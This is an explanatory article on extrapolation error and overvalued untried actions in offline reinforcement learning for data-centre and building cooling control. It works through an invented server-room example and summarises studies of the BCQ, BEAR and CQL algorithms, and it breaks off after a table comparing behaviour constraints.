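# Extrapolation error and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning for infrastructure control

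## Learning a controller from operating logs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, and adjusts its choices to collect more of a numerical reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns a control policy from a fixed set of recorded data and does not interact with the live system until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the field by this restriction in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

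Cooling plants, power grids and communication networks suit offline reinforcement learning because they already log their sensor readings and control settings, often every few minutes. But these logs cover only what the previous controller did under the conditions it met. They can therefore lack some actions or entire operating conditions, and these two gaps cause different failures.

### Why operators train from logs

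Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use, so better control can save money. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for savings by experimenting, for instance by turning the fans down, but the servers may then overheat and shut down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) gives this risk as one reason for training away from the live plant. Zhan and colleagues consider training on the real system nearly impossible. Even after they had a finished controller, the operator of their commercial data centre in China at first let them control only four air-cooling units in each room.

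Exploration on working infrastructure is difficult but possible. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes work by Lazic and colleagues in which a controller learned a linear model of a large commercial data centre by exploring randomly within safe limits. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a controller to run two chiller plants, which supply chilled water to large buildings. They let it try some uncertain settings and retrained it every day on the newest data. But people first had to specify the safe limits, which for these plants included 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings.

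Live learning is also slow. A plant that logs every five minutes yields about 300 records a day, and Luo and colleagues report that a facility manager expects a new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning), Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe simulated building experiments in which a controller learned from scratch over three million steps, which would take more than 28 years at five minutes a step.

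A good simulator of the plant would remove both the danger and the wait, but building one can be difficult. Physics-based building models exist, but Luo and colleagues note that the effort of making one is hard to justify for an older building unless the building is due for major new equipment. Server rooms are even harder to simulate. Zhan and colleagues argue that simulations of their airflow and heat need delicate calibration and still differ enough from the real room to make the resulting controllers hard to deploy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes models of batch processes in the chemical industry as slow and expensive to construct.

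The logs already exist, and Wang and colleagues consider it a waste not to use them. Many algorithms for training controllers on such logs have been published, but it is less clear how well the controllers work in service. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployed cooling controllers lags behind the development of methods.

### A server room and the terms that describe it

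The example throughout is an invented server room. Its log covers a year at five-minute intervals. The servers drew between 400 and 600 kW, and all the cooling fans ran together at either 70% or 80% of full speed. Both speeds occurred across the whole range of loads. At full speed the fans would draw 50 kW in total. The air reaching the servers must stay below 25°C. These figures are similar to those of the two real rooms in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, where the servers drew about 550 and 610 kW on average and the cooling units about 25 and 37 kW.

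The **state** is everything the controller knows about the plant at one moment. In the example, it is the server load, the air temperatures and the temperature of the incoming chilled water. Real states are larger. Zhan and colleagues used around 80 numbers per room, including some, such as server power, that the cooling system cannot influence. Luo and colleagues selected 50 of the 176 measurements available at their plant. No such list is complete, so Wang and colleagues gave their controllers the last 20 or 30 observations instead of only the latest.

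An **action** is one setting of everything the controller may adjust. In this example, it is a single fan speed. With 11 cooling units, each with a fan and a water valve, an action would be a list of 22 numbers.

The **reward** scores each step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy the plant consumed in five minutes and handled the temperature limits as separate constraints. Zhan and colleagues used a single formula that subtracts the cube of each fan speed (because fan power rises with the cube of speed), the valve openings, and penalties of the form $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is a temperature and $\rho$ its limit. Each penalty is close to zero well below the limit and grows almost linearly above it. The example's simpler reward is the negative of the fan power in kilowatts, with a large deduction whenever the air exceeds 25°C. By the cube rule, the fans draw 25.6 kW at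 80% speed, 17.2 kW at 70% and 3.2 kW at 40%.

The **discount factor** $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Zhan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. With five-minute steps, energy saved an hour from now counts for 89% as much as energy saved immediately, and energy saved a day from now counts for about 6%. Wang and colleagues used 0.9, which would reduce the weight to 28% after an hour. The choice matters in a building because its walls and water loops store heat for hours.

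A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. "Run the fans at 80% whenever the load exceeds 500 kW, otherwise at 70%" is a policy. So is a trained neural network. The **behaviour policy** is whatever produced the logged actions, and one can estimate it by counting:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde a} N(s,\tilde a)}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of log records with state $s$ and action $a$. If the log has 1,000 records at a load near 500 kW, 700 at 80% fan speed and 300 at 70%, the behaviour policy at that load assigns probability 0.7 to 80% speed, 0.3 to 70% speed, and zero to any other speed, such as 40%.

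A **Q-value**, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. A controller can use Q-values to choose the action with the highest value in each state. Luo and colleagues' controller worked almost exactly this way. At every step it generated up to 100,000 permitted settings, discarded those likely to break a temperature or flow limit, and scored the rest.

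Q-values obey the **Bellman equation**, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible next states. Process engineers often write the same equation with costs instead of rewards, as Bloor and colleagues do, and then minimize the value.

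Suppose the policy in the server room holds the fans at 80% permanently, and the air never gets too warm. Each step earns −25.6 and the discount weights $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots$ add up to 100, so the Q-value of 80% is −2,560. If the controller instead runs the fans at 70% for one step and then returns to 80%, the Bellman equation gives −17.2 + 0.99 × (−2,560), or about −2,552. The two Q-values differ by only about 8, so an error of half a per cent in either estimate can reverse their order. A controller that ranks actions by Q-value therefore needs quite accurate estimates.

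### Why plant logs are narrow

Most plants use either a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop or a rule set as their controller. A PID loop adjusts a valve or fan according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. A rule set switches equipment on and off and sets targets according to fixed conditions. Both respond the same way to the same readings. Operators want this consistency, but it means the logs contain little information about the effects of other actions.

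Luo and colleagues encountered a severe form of this problem in chiller plants. Their historical data came from a fully deterministic rule set, and many of the settings never changed in the whole record. They trained a model to predict energy use from state and action, but it learned to ignore the actions because it could predict well from weather and building load alone. The test data contained the same frozen settings, so the measured error didn't reveal the fault. Such a model is useless for control because it forecasts the same energy use whatever the controller does. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They corrected part of it by choosing the inputs more carefully. For some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps running, they discarded the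 rule set's data and trained only on records from their own exploring controller, though the old log was about ten times as large.

PID control produces similar logs. In one of the rooms that Zhan and colleagues studied, several fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods, and when the load on a server rack dropped sharply and then recovered, the PID-controlled unit did not change its fan speed. Logging such operation for longer adds rows but hardly any variety, which limits even their logs of 15 and 20 months.

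Wang and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness in simulated buildings. The broad log held everything a controller did while learning from scratch, with random noise added to its action at every step. The narrow log came from the same kind of controller after training, with noise at only one step in ten. On the broad log, standard algorithms that normally collect new data as they learn eventually reached good results, as did three algorithms designed for fixed data. On the narrow log, the standard algorithms did much worse, while the other three still performed well. An operator would consider the narrow log's data better, since an expert controller had produced them. In further experiments, Wang and colleagues found that good training required some poor decisions in the log. Noise at one step in ten is a lot by industrial standards, so a real PID log may be narrower than either log in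 this comparison.

Operating logs contain few examples of rare events. A year of data at five-minute intervals has about 105,000 rows. A six-hour cooling failure fills 72 of them, and those rows show only one response, usually that of whoever was on duty. Data cleaning can reduce the examples further. Luo and colleagues removed faulty readings that they could not repair, which was sensible but may also leave a controller without examples of faulty sensors to learn from.

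### Untried actions and unvisited states

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the two gaps separately in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). An untried action is one that the behaviour policy never takes in a given logged state. An unvisited state is one that the log does not contain. In the server room, a 40% fan speed at a load of 500 kW is an untried action, and a load of 800 kW is an unvisited state.

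| | Fan speed found in the log (70% or 80%) | Fan speed absent from the log (such as 40% or 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged state** (load of 500 kW) | Supported by data: the log shows what followed | Untried action: the log shows the state, but not what this speed does in it |
| **Unlogged state** (load of 800 kW) | Unvisited state: a familiar speed with an unknown effect | Unvisited state: neither the load nor the speed is in the log |

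The bottom row has the same label twice because Mao and colleagues apply the term "untried" only to actions in logged states. They do so because training updates Q-values only at states in the log, so the actions the controller might take at 800 kW don't enter the calculation and can't corrupt it. Untried actions cause trouble during training, when the algorithm has to estimate their value, while an unvisited state causes trouble once the controller is in service and has to act in it.

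The border between logged and unlogged is less sharp in a real plant than in the table. No two readings of 80 sensors are identical, so "logged" has to mean "close to something in the log", and how close is a matter of judgement. A combination of familiar conditions can also be unlogged. The log may include a 500 kW load and chilled water at 16°C, but never both at the same time. The same applies to actions. If the room's old rule used 80% speed only above 500 kW, then 80% at 450 kW would be an untried action, however often 80% appears elsewhere in the log.

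### Where unvisited states come from

Mao and colleagues give three reasons a controller may encounter states that are missing from the logs. The first is the controller's own behaviour. For example, holding a fan speed of 40% for an hour could warm the room to unrecorded temperatures, and the controller must then choose its next action from there. The second is chance. The plant may be in an unlogged state when the controller takes over, and even a logged action in a logged state can have an unusual result. The third is disturbance from outside.

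For infrastructure, the third covers many things. A heat wave warms the air into which a plant must reject its heat. Customers install or move servers, and Zhan and colleagues list changing loads and server positions among the main difficulties of cooling a room. Equipment breaks down. Luo and colleagues observe that demand in commercial buildings follows the number of people inside, so it varies much more than in a typical Google data centre.

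Some outside changes are harder to notice because they alter the plant without altering its readings. Mineral scale and dirt reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them, which makes the readings jump. Engineers changed the software that passes commands to the equipment several times during the trials of Luo and colleagues. After a repair or software change of this kind, a state may look exactly like thousands in the log, but the same action now has a different effect. A check of coverage, meaning how much of the range of states and actions the log contains, would show no gap. Zhan and colleagues deal with slow changes by collecting new data every few months and retraining, which helps only after the change has been in the log for a while.

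Caution about actions can prevent unvisited states that the controller would cause, but not those caused by outside events. A controller that kept strictly to the logged fan speeds would be unlikely to overheat the server room at loads in the logs, but it could not stop a customer from filling the empty racks and raising the load to 800 kW.

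## How untried actions come to be overvalued

The server room's log records what happened at 70% and 80% fan speed but has no data for 40%. A Q-network, a neural network that outputs a Q-value for any state and action, still returns a value for 40%. If that value is too high, the controller will choose 40% once it is in service. Even before then, the error affects training, because the algorithm uses the value for 40% to calculate the Q-values of 70% and 80%. This spreads the error to speeds that the log covers well.

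### The failure in the server room

Suppose the load is 500 kW and the room stays in the same state at either logged speed. For simpler arithmetic, let the reward for a five-minute step be 1.0 at 70% and 0.9 at 80%, instead of the negative kilowatts used earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 100 for running at 70% permanently and 99.9 for running at 80% for one step and at 70% from then on. Training should produce these two Q-values.

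On its first pass through the log, the network fits the rewards alone. Suppose it draws a straight line through the two data points. The line rises by 0.1 for every ten-percentage-point cut in fan speed, so the predicted reward at 40% is 1.3, which is 0.3 higher than at 70%. Slower fans do use less electricity, but the prediction for 40% is wrong because the room would overheat at that speed and incur a large deduction. No record contains a deduction because the air stayed below 25°C throughout the log. Any well-run plant has this problem because its operators avoid harmful settings. Its log shows the savings from milder settings but none of the penalties for extreme ones.

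From the second pass on, the algorithm calculates a training target for each record:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman equation with the best available action in place of the policy's action. The maximum is taken over every permitted speed, including those absent from the log, and in the server room it is always at 40%. The target for 70% on the second pass is therefore 1.0 + 0.99 × 1.3, or about 2.29, although two steps at 70% are worth only 1.99. The target for 80% is 0.1 lower, so the line keeps its slope and again puts 40% at 0.3 above 70%. The third pass uses this inflated estimate for 40% in its own targets. Calculating one Q-value from the current estimate of another in this way is called bootstrapping.

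| Pass | Estimate for 40% | Estimate for 70% | Correct value of 70% over as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.29 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 129.1 | 128.8 | 99.3 |
| Limit | 130.0 | 129.7 | 100.0 |

The estimate for 70% stops rising when $Q = 1.0 + 0.99\,(Q + 0.3)$, which gives 129.7. This is almost 30% too high, even though every reward in the log is accurate. The overestimate can't be detected from the training error, which is zero at this limit because the estimates for both logged speeds match their targets exactly.

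In general, if the favoured untried action is valued $\varepsilon$ above the best logged one, the logged values end up too high by $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\varepsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99 and $9\varepsilon$ at 0.9. Lowering the discount factor reduces the relative error by less, because it also shrinks the correct values. At 0.9, the correct value of the 70% action is 10 and the estimate settles at 12.7, which is still 27% too high.

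Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state does not change which action the controller picks. The controller picks 40% because of the 0.3, and would do so without the extra 29.7. But the inflation differs between states. Values are inflated where the fitted line slopes up towards the untried speeds and stay correct where it slopes down. The algorithm will then favour actions that lead to states with inflated values, and it can rank two actions wrongly even if the log contains thousands of examples of both.

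### Why errors lean upwards and keep growing

Untried actions can be overvalued even when the network's errors don't lean in an unlucky direction, as the straight line's did in the server room. Suppose 70% is worth exactly 100 and three untried speeds are each worth 99. The network's estimate for each untried speed is independently either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance, so each estimate is right on average. In seven cases out of eight, at least one of the three is too high, and the maximum is then 101. The maximum therefore averages about 100.9, more than the best action's true value of 100, and the next pass builds on that inflated figure.

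Fakoor and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of the true values. The excess grows with the spread of the errors, which is widest where data are scarce. It also grows with the number of candidates if their errors are largely independent. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues scored up to 100,000 settings at a step, any of which could have scored highest because of an error.

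With many continuous settings, an algorithm often cannot score every action, so it trains two networks, an arrangement called actor-critic. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor outputs an action. Actor-critic has no explicit maximum but fails in the same way, because training adjusts the actor's output towards higher Q-value estimates, even past the last logged action.

The server-room estimate settles because the gap between the values of 40% and 70% stays at 0.3. In a neural network the gap can widen, because raising the values of logged actions tends to raise the values of nearby untried actions. If the network's estimate for 40% were always 2% higher than its estimate for 70%, each pass would multiply the previous estimate by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098, and the values would grow without limit. Fakoor and colleagues describe this cycle and show that Q-values explode in a standard actor-critic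 algorithm. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, prove that ordinary gradient descent can diverge this way.

A controller learning on the live plant would make the same error at first, but it would then run the fans at 40%, record the overheating, and lower its estimate. Overvaluation can be useful there because it leads the controller to try actions it knows little about. Offline training adds no records at 40% to the log, so nothing contradicts the estimate however long training continues.

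Gulcehre and colleagues removed the repeated maximum from training. Their network learned the value of the behaviour policy, using the next action in the log, and the controller chose the highest-valued action only once deployed. They also added a penalty that ranks logged actions from successful episodes above the others. Overestimation fell by orders of magnitude, but both changes were made at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the fall was due to removing the maximum.

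### The experiments that identified the error

The term "extrapolation error" comes from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019; preprint 2018). The algorithms of the time were "off-policy", meaning they could in principle learn from data collected by any controller. In practice, they nearly always learned from data that an earlier version of the same controller had just collected, so the data stayed close to what the current version would do.

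Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to three related causes. The first, absent data, explains the error in the server room. When the log has no records near an action, the estimate of that action's value can be arbitrarily bad. The second, model bias, can affect even logged actions, because a finite log misstates the odds of what follows them. If the 300 records at 70% speed include no pump failure, the Q-value of 70% doesn't account for that risk. In a plant with no randomness, a single record of each state and action would remove this bias, but a random plant may require an unlimited number. The third, training mismatch, arises because the algorithm samples records uniformly and so fits the common ones best. If only 1% of the log were at 70%, large errors there would hardly affect the total training error, even if the new policy ran at 70% all the time. Giving rare records more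 weight helps with mismatch but not with actions that have no records.

They also show that a controller can choose badly even when the logged Q-values are correct. Their example has two states, A and B, and two actions, 0 and 1. Taking action 1 in state A earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The best policy takes action 1 in A, which leads to B, and action 0 in B, which leads back to A. A log of this policy has one record of each action. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that averages over similar records, values both records correctly, at about 50.3 and 49.7 for a discount of 0.99. But because it has only one example of each action, it assigns that action the same value in the other state. Action 1 therefore looks better in both states, and the policy always chooses it.

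The main experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm. One DDPG controller operated the robot and filled a data set, and a second learned from that data without ever operating the robot. Fujimoto and colleagues collected the data in three ways:

- **Final buffer.** The first controller learned from scratch for a million steps with strong random noise on its actions. The second then trained on everything the first had done. The data were large and varied, but the second controller still did worse and its Q-values were unstable.
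- **Concurrent.** Both controllers learned at the same time from the same growing data set, to which only the first contributed. The second did much worse in every trial, and its Q-values diverged while those of the first stayed stable.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained controller supplied a million steps of expert operation. The second controller soon began taking actions that the expert never took, its Q-values diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn.

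The concurrent experiment is the most informative because the two controllers used the same algorithm and learned from the same data. They started from different random networks, and only the first controller added its actions to the data. When the first controller overvalued an action, it tried the action and recorded the result. The second controller's overvalued actions went untested unless the first happened to take them.

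Fujimoto and colleagues had a simulator, so they could check the Q-values in a way that an operator with only logged data cannot. They sampled 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the current policy from each one to the end of the episode, and compared the resulting rewards with the Q-values.

DDPG did learn successfully on two much smaller problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from 5,000 steps of purely random actions. Those actions covered most of what could happen in the two problems, so few actions remained untried. A plant with dozens of fans and valves has far too many combinations of settings for random actions to cover.

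### How the error travels through the data

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analysed how errors pass from one Q-value to the next. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error after pass $k$, measured against the Q-value of the best possible policy. Let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the error newly made on that pass, which is the distance between the network's output and the correct target given the previous estimates. Then

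$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Each pass carries over the discounted error of the next state's worst-estimated action and adds a new error. With a discount of 0.99, new errors of at most 0.3 per pass can accumulate to 30; the same kind of sum raised the server-room estimate by 29.7. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only for state-action pairs in the log, so it can stay large indefinitely for untried actions.

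Kumar and colleagues trained SAC (soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm than DDPG) on expert data from a simulated running robot, using data sets of different sizes. The controllers earned negative total rewards while their Q-values were large and positive, and adding data did not close the gap. More data usually reduces overfitting, so this result rules out ordinary overfitting as the explanation. More expert records contain more of the same actions, just as a longer PID log repeats the same fan speeds.

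TD3, a successor to DDPG with added measures against overestimation, often did well on data from a random policy and failed on data from a near-optimal one. A random policy gives every action some chance of appearing in the log, but an expert's log contains hardly any bad actions, so the network has little data from which to learn that they are bad.

If untried actions cause the error, the algorithm could leave them out of its targets. Kumar and colleagues bound what this would cost. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the algorithm may consider, $V^{\pi_k}$ the value of the policy it reaches, and $V^*$ the value of the best possible policy. Then, in the long run,

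$$\mathbb{E}\,|V^{\pi_k}(s)-V^*(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average new error under the worst policy in the set. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the permitted policies can depart from the logged data. It is 1 if the set contains only the behaviour policy, and it can be infinite if some policy reaches states or actions that are not in the log. $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures how much value the set excludes. Permitting more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$. In the server room, a set that permits running at 40% makes the first term very large, and a set that contains only the old mixture of speeds excludes the saving from running at 70% throughout. A set that permits the logged speeds in any proportion avoids both problems.

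The bound is too loose to predict the loss at a real plant, because the factor in front is 9,900 when the discount is 0.99. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a grid where the goal is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the logged behaviour mostly heads for the bottom-right. With no restriction on actions, large errors spread from rarely logged squares into well-logged ones. When the algorithm only evaluated the logged behaviour, the errors were smaller but the route stayed poor. A restriction between these extremes gave the best result. Kumar's group built a remedy called BEAR on this kind of restriction, and Fujimoto's group built one called BCQ.

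### Inside and outside the range of logged actions

Untried actions differ in how far the network must extrapolate. It has data on both sides of 75% fan speed but on only one side of 40%. The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the logged actions, generalizes this distinction. For a single fan speed, it is the interval from 70% to 80%. For several fans and valves, it is a region with the most extreme logged combinations at its corners.

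*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) locates the worst errors outside the hull and attributes them to the networks. Most Q-networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network of these units tends towards a straight line beyond its data, much like the line in the server room example, so a Q-value that is rising at the edge of the hull keeps rising outside it.

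The paper tests this on D4RL, a standard collection of data sets for offline reinforcement learning. The first step is to train a Q-network using only the actions that came next in the data, so that no maximum can inflate the targets. The second is to train a policy to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The paper then measures the norm of the chosen action, which is its distance from the centre of the permitted range, where 1 is the largest distance possible.

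| Data set | Logged actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, moderately skilled data | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The permitted range in these tasks is a box, so a norm near 1 occurs only near its corners, where every motor is close to its limit. In a cooling plant, this would mean setting every fan and valve to its minimum or maximum. The risk grows with the number of settings, because the chosen action can leave the hull if the estimated value slopes upward along any one of them. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, barely changed the result. It limits how high the estimates can go, but the highest estimate can still be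 at the edge of the box.

The norms show where the highest estimates fall, but not how errors inside and outside the hull compare in size. The claim about error size rests on the argument about straight lines. The hull is also harder to draw for a real plant than for a textbook example, because its definition uses the actions logged in one state and a plant's states never recur exactly. The hull therefore has to enclose actions from similar states. An action inside it is not necessarily safe, but data on several sides constrain its estimate.

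### Tests in a simulated building and data centre

The experiments described so far used robots and small puzzles, but Wang and colleagues looked for the same failure in heating and cooling. They simulated two buildings. The first has 13 zones of homes and offices, and its controller sets five temperatures and airflows. The second is a two-zone data centre with four such settings. For each building, they trained controllers on a year of weather from each of four places and tested them on weather from a fifth. They used Greek locations for the first building. For the data centre, they trained on four American locations and tested on Hong Kong.

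The broad log described earlier is called "Final Buffer" and the narrow one "Trained". The standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, did badly only on Trained. BCQ, TD3+BC (a version of TD3 that also imitates the logged actions) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) coped with both logs. These three also learned faster on Final Buffer, and CQL tended to do best. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to actors that drift freely towards whatever the critic overvalues. The failures fit that explanation, but the researchers measured performance by reward, temperature and power, which do not measure overvaluation itself.

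Wang and colleagues got a better result on Final Buffer than Fujimoto and colleagues did with data collected in much the same way. Wang and colleagues used newer algorithms, three times as many steps and a discount of 0.9, which makes the same extrapolation error add far less to the logged values. Neither study shows which difference mattered.

Wang and colleagues also compared learned controllers with a rule set. The table gives results for the test weather. "History" refers to the 20 or 30 past observations that some controllers received. A violation is a zone temperature outside a band of 1°C in the mixed-use building or 2°C in the data centre.

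| Building and controller | Average reward | Temperature violations | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use, rule set | 0.07 | 35.0% | 17.50 kW |
| Mixed-use, learned without history | 0.21 | 46.0% | 18.99 kW |
| Mixed-use, learned with history | 0.33 | 28.0% | 15.38 kW |
| Data centre, rule set | −0.02 | 30.9% | 136.8 kW |
| Data centre, learned without history | 0.57 | 4.13% | 127.6 kW |
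| Data centre, learned with history | 0.47 | 2.36% | 143.9 kW |

The study's headline figures, a 12.1% power saving in the mixed-use building and a 28.5-percentage-point fall in data-centre violations, come from this comparison. The fall in violations came with 5% higher power use than under the rule set. But the learned controllers in the table are TD3 and SAC trained with access to the simulator. Wang and colleagues say CQL controllers trained offline on data from such controllers performed similarly, although the table does not list them separately.

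Their finding that a good log contains some poor decisions comes from tests of data quality. They measured quality by a "regret ratio", which is how far the reward from a stretch of logged operation fell short of a well-trained controller's, as a fraction of that controller's reward. They varied the ratio by adding random noise to an expert's actions at a chosen share of steps, which raised it almost linearly, and then trained CQL on each log. In the data centre, with the mildest noise, the best controller came from a log with noise at 20% of steps. The best share fell to 10% with stronger noise and to 5%, the lowest they tried, with the strongest. In the mixed-use building, the best share was between 30% and 50%.

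Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of imperfect logs to "stitching", in which an offline algorithm joins good parts of several mediocre runs, provided the log contains enough variety. The mechanism in the server room suggests a further reason, since a log that includes some poor actions gives the network evidence that they are poor. Noise of 0.1 on their scale moves a data-centre temperature setting by 1.5°C. An operator planning to train from logs might therefore benefit from deliberately varying the settings slightly, within safe limits.

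The amount of data mattered less. Cutting the logs from a million records to 100,000, or about a year of data at five-minute intervals, did not noticeably harm the CQL controllers. Many plants already have that much data. But these logs had noise at 20% of steps in the data centre and 50% in the mixed-use building, so the result does not show that a year of logs from undisturbed PID control would be enough.

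The data-quality results of Wang and colleagues look better than an operator could count on. Each training epoch yields a slightly different controller, and they ran every one in the simulator and reported the best. An operator with only a log would have to choose a controller without running any of them, and could at most equal the reported score from the same training run. The choice can matter a good deal, since Kumar and colleagues found that performance sometimes declined over long training even with BEAR. Q-values don't help an operator choose, because in the server room they rise with every epoch, so picking the epoch with the highest estimate would select the most inflated one.

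## Keeping the controller close to logged actions

Since untried actions cause the overvaluation, the most direct remedy is to keep the controller from choosing them. The simplest way is imitation, also called behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the logged action from the state and the controller takes the predicted action. Imitation needs no Q-values and so has no extrapolation error, but it performs only about as well as the log. Suppose the server room's fans ran at 80% in seven records out of ten and at 70% in the other three. A perfect imitator would earn 0.93 per step on average, or 93 in total, while a controller that always ran the fans at 70% would earn 100. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that imitation can perform poorly when a log mixes expert behaviour with irrelevant behaviour.

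A behaviour constraint is a compromise between imitation and ordinary Q-learning. The controller still learns Q-values and favours actions with high values, but a rule or penalty keeps its choices close to the logged actions.

### BCQ: choosing among generated actions

Fujimoto and colleagues followed their diagnosis of extrapolation error with a remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). Its simplest form is for a plant with few enough states and actions to list. The training target becomes

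$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log. The maximum now covers only the actions that the log contains for the next state. In the server room, these are 70% and 80%, so the estimates settle at the correct 100 and 99.9, and the false advantage of 40% never enters a target.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this form does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state if the plant has no randomness and the log also contains an action taken from every next state it records. Continuous recording satisfies the second condition, but real plants have randomness. They also never repeat a state exactly, so the method has to use the actions logged in similar states.

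BCQ therefore trains a generative model $G$, a network that produces random actions resembling those logged in similar states. The controller draws $n$ candidates from it. A second network, $\xi$, adjusts each candidate by at most $\Phi$, and the controller takes the one with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s) = \underset{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)}{\arg\max}\; Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(s),\quad i = 1,\dots,n$$

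The number of candidates $n$ and the maximum adjustment $\Phi$ determine how strongly BCQ is constrained. It imitates the log with one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and adjustments as wide as the permitted range. In the server room, the chance of drawing a speed of 70% would be 30% with one candidate and 97% with ten. A $\Phi$ of five percentage points would also let the controller try speeds between 65% and 85%.

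BCQ has a further safeguard against uncertain future states. It trains two Q-networks and sets the target using $\lambda$ times the lower estimate plus $1-\lambda$ times the higher one. If the networks estimate 98 and 104 and $\lambda$ is 0.75, the target uses 99.5. A higher $\lambda$ lowers the target for actions that lead to states where the networks disagree.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots, using the three kinds of data described earlier and a fourth of 100,000 steps by a flawed expert. This expert acted at random 30% of the time, and its other actions had strong noise added. BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on all four datasets. It easily beat the flawed expert, although plain imitation did better than BCQ on the clean expert data.

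### Matching frequencies or staying within the logged set

Ten candidates are enough to find an action that makes up 30% of the log. But if 70% speed made up only 1% of the log, ten candidates would include it less than 10% of the time, and BCQ would usually run at 80% even with perfect Q-values. Kumar and colleagues object to such constraints because they tie the new policy to how often the old one took each action. If the old controller chose almost uniformly among all actions, a policy that matches its frequencies will also act almost at random, even though the log has plenty of data on every action.

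The effect is easiest to calculate for a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

If the algorithm subtracts $\kappa$ times this divergence from the reward, the best policy in a state has probabilities proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\kappa}$. In the server room, the two logged speeds are 70% and 80%, and the Q-value of 70% is 0.1 higher. The table shows the share of time the controller would run at 70%.

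| Constraint | 70% speed in 30% of records | 70% speed in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\kappa = 1$ | 32% | 1.1% |
| KL penalty, $\kappa = 0.1$ | 54% | 2.7% |
| KL penalty, $\kappa = 0.02$ | 98.5% | 60% |
| Any mixture of logged speeds | 100% | 100% |

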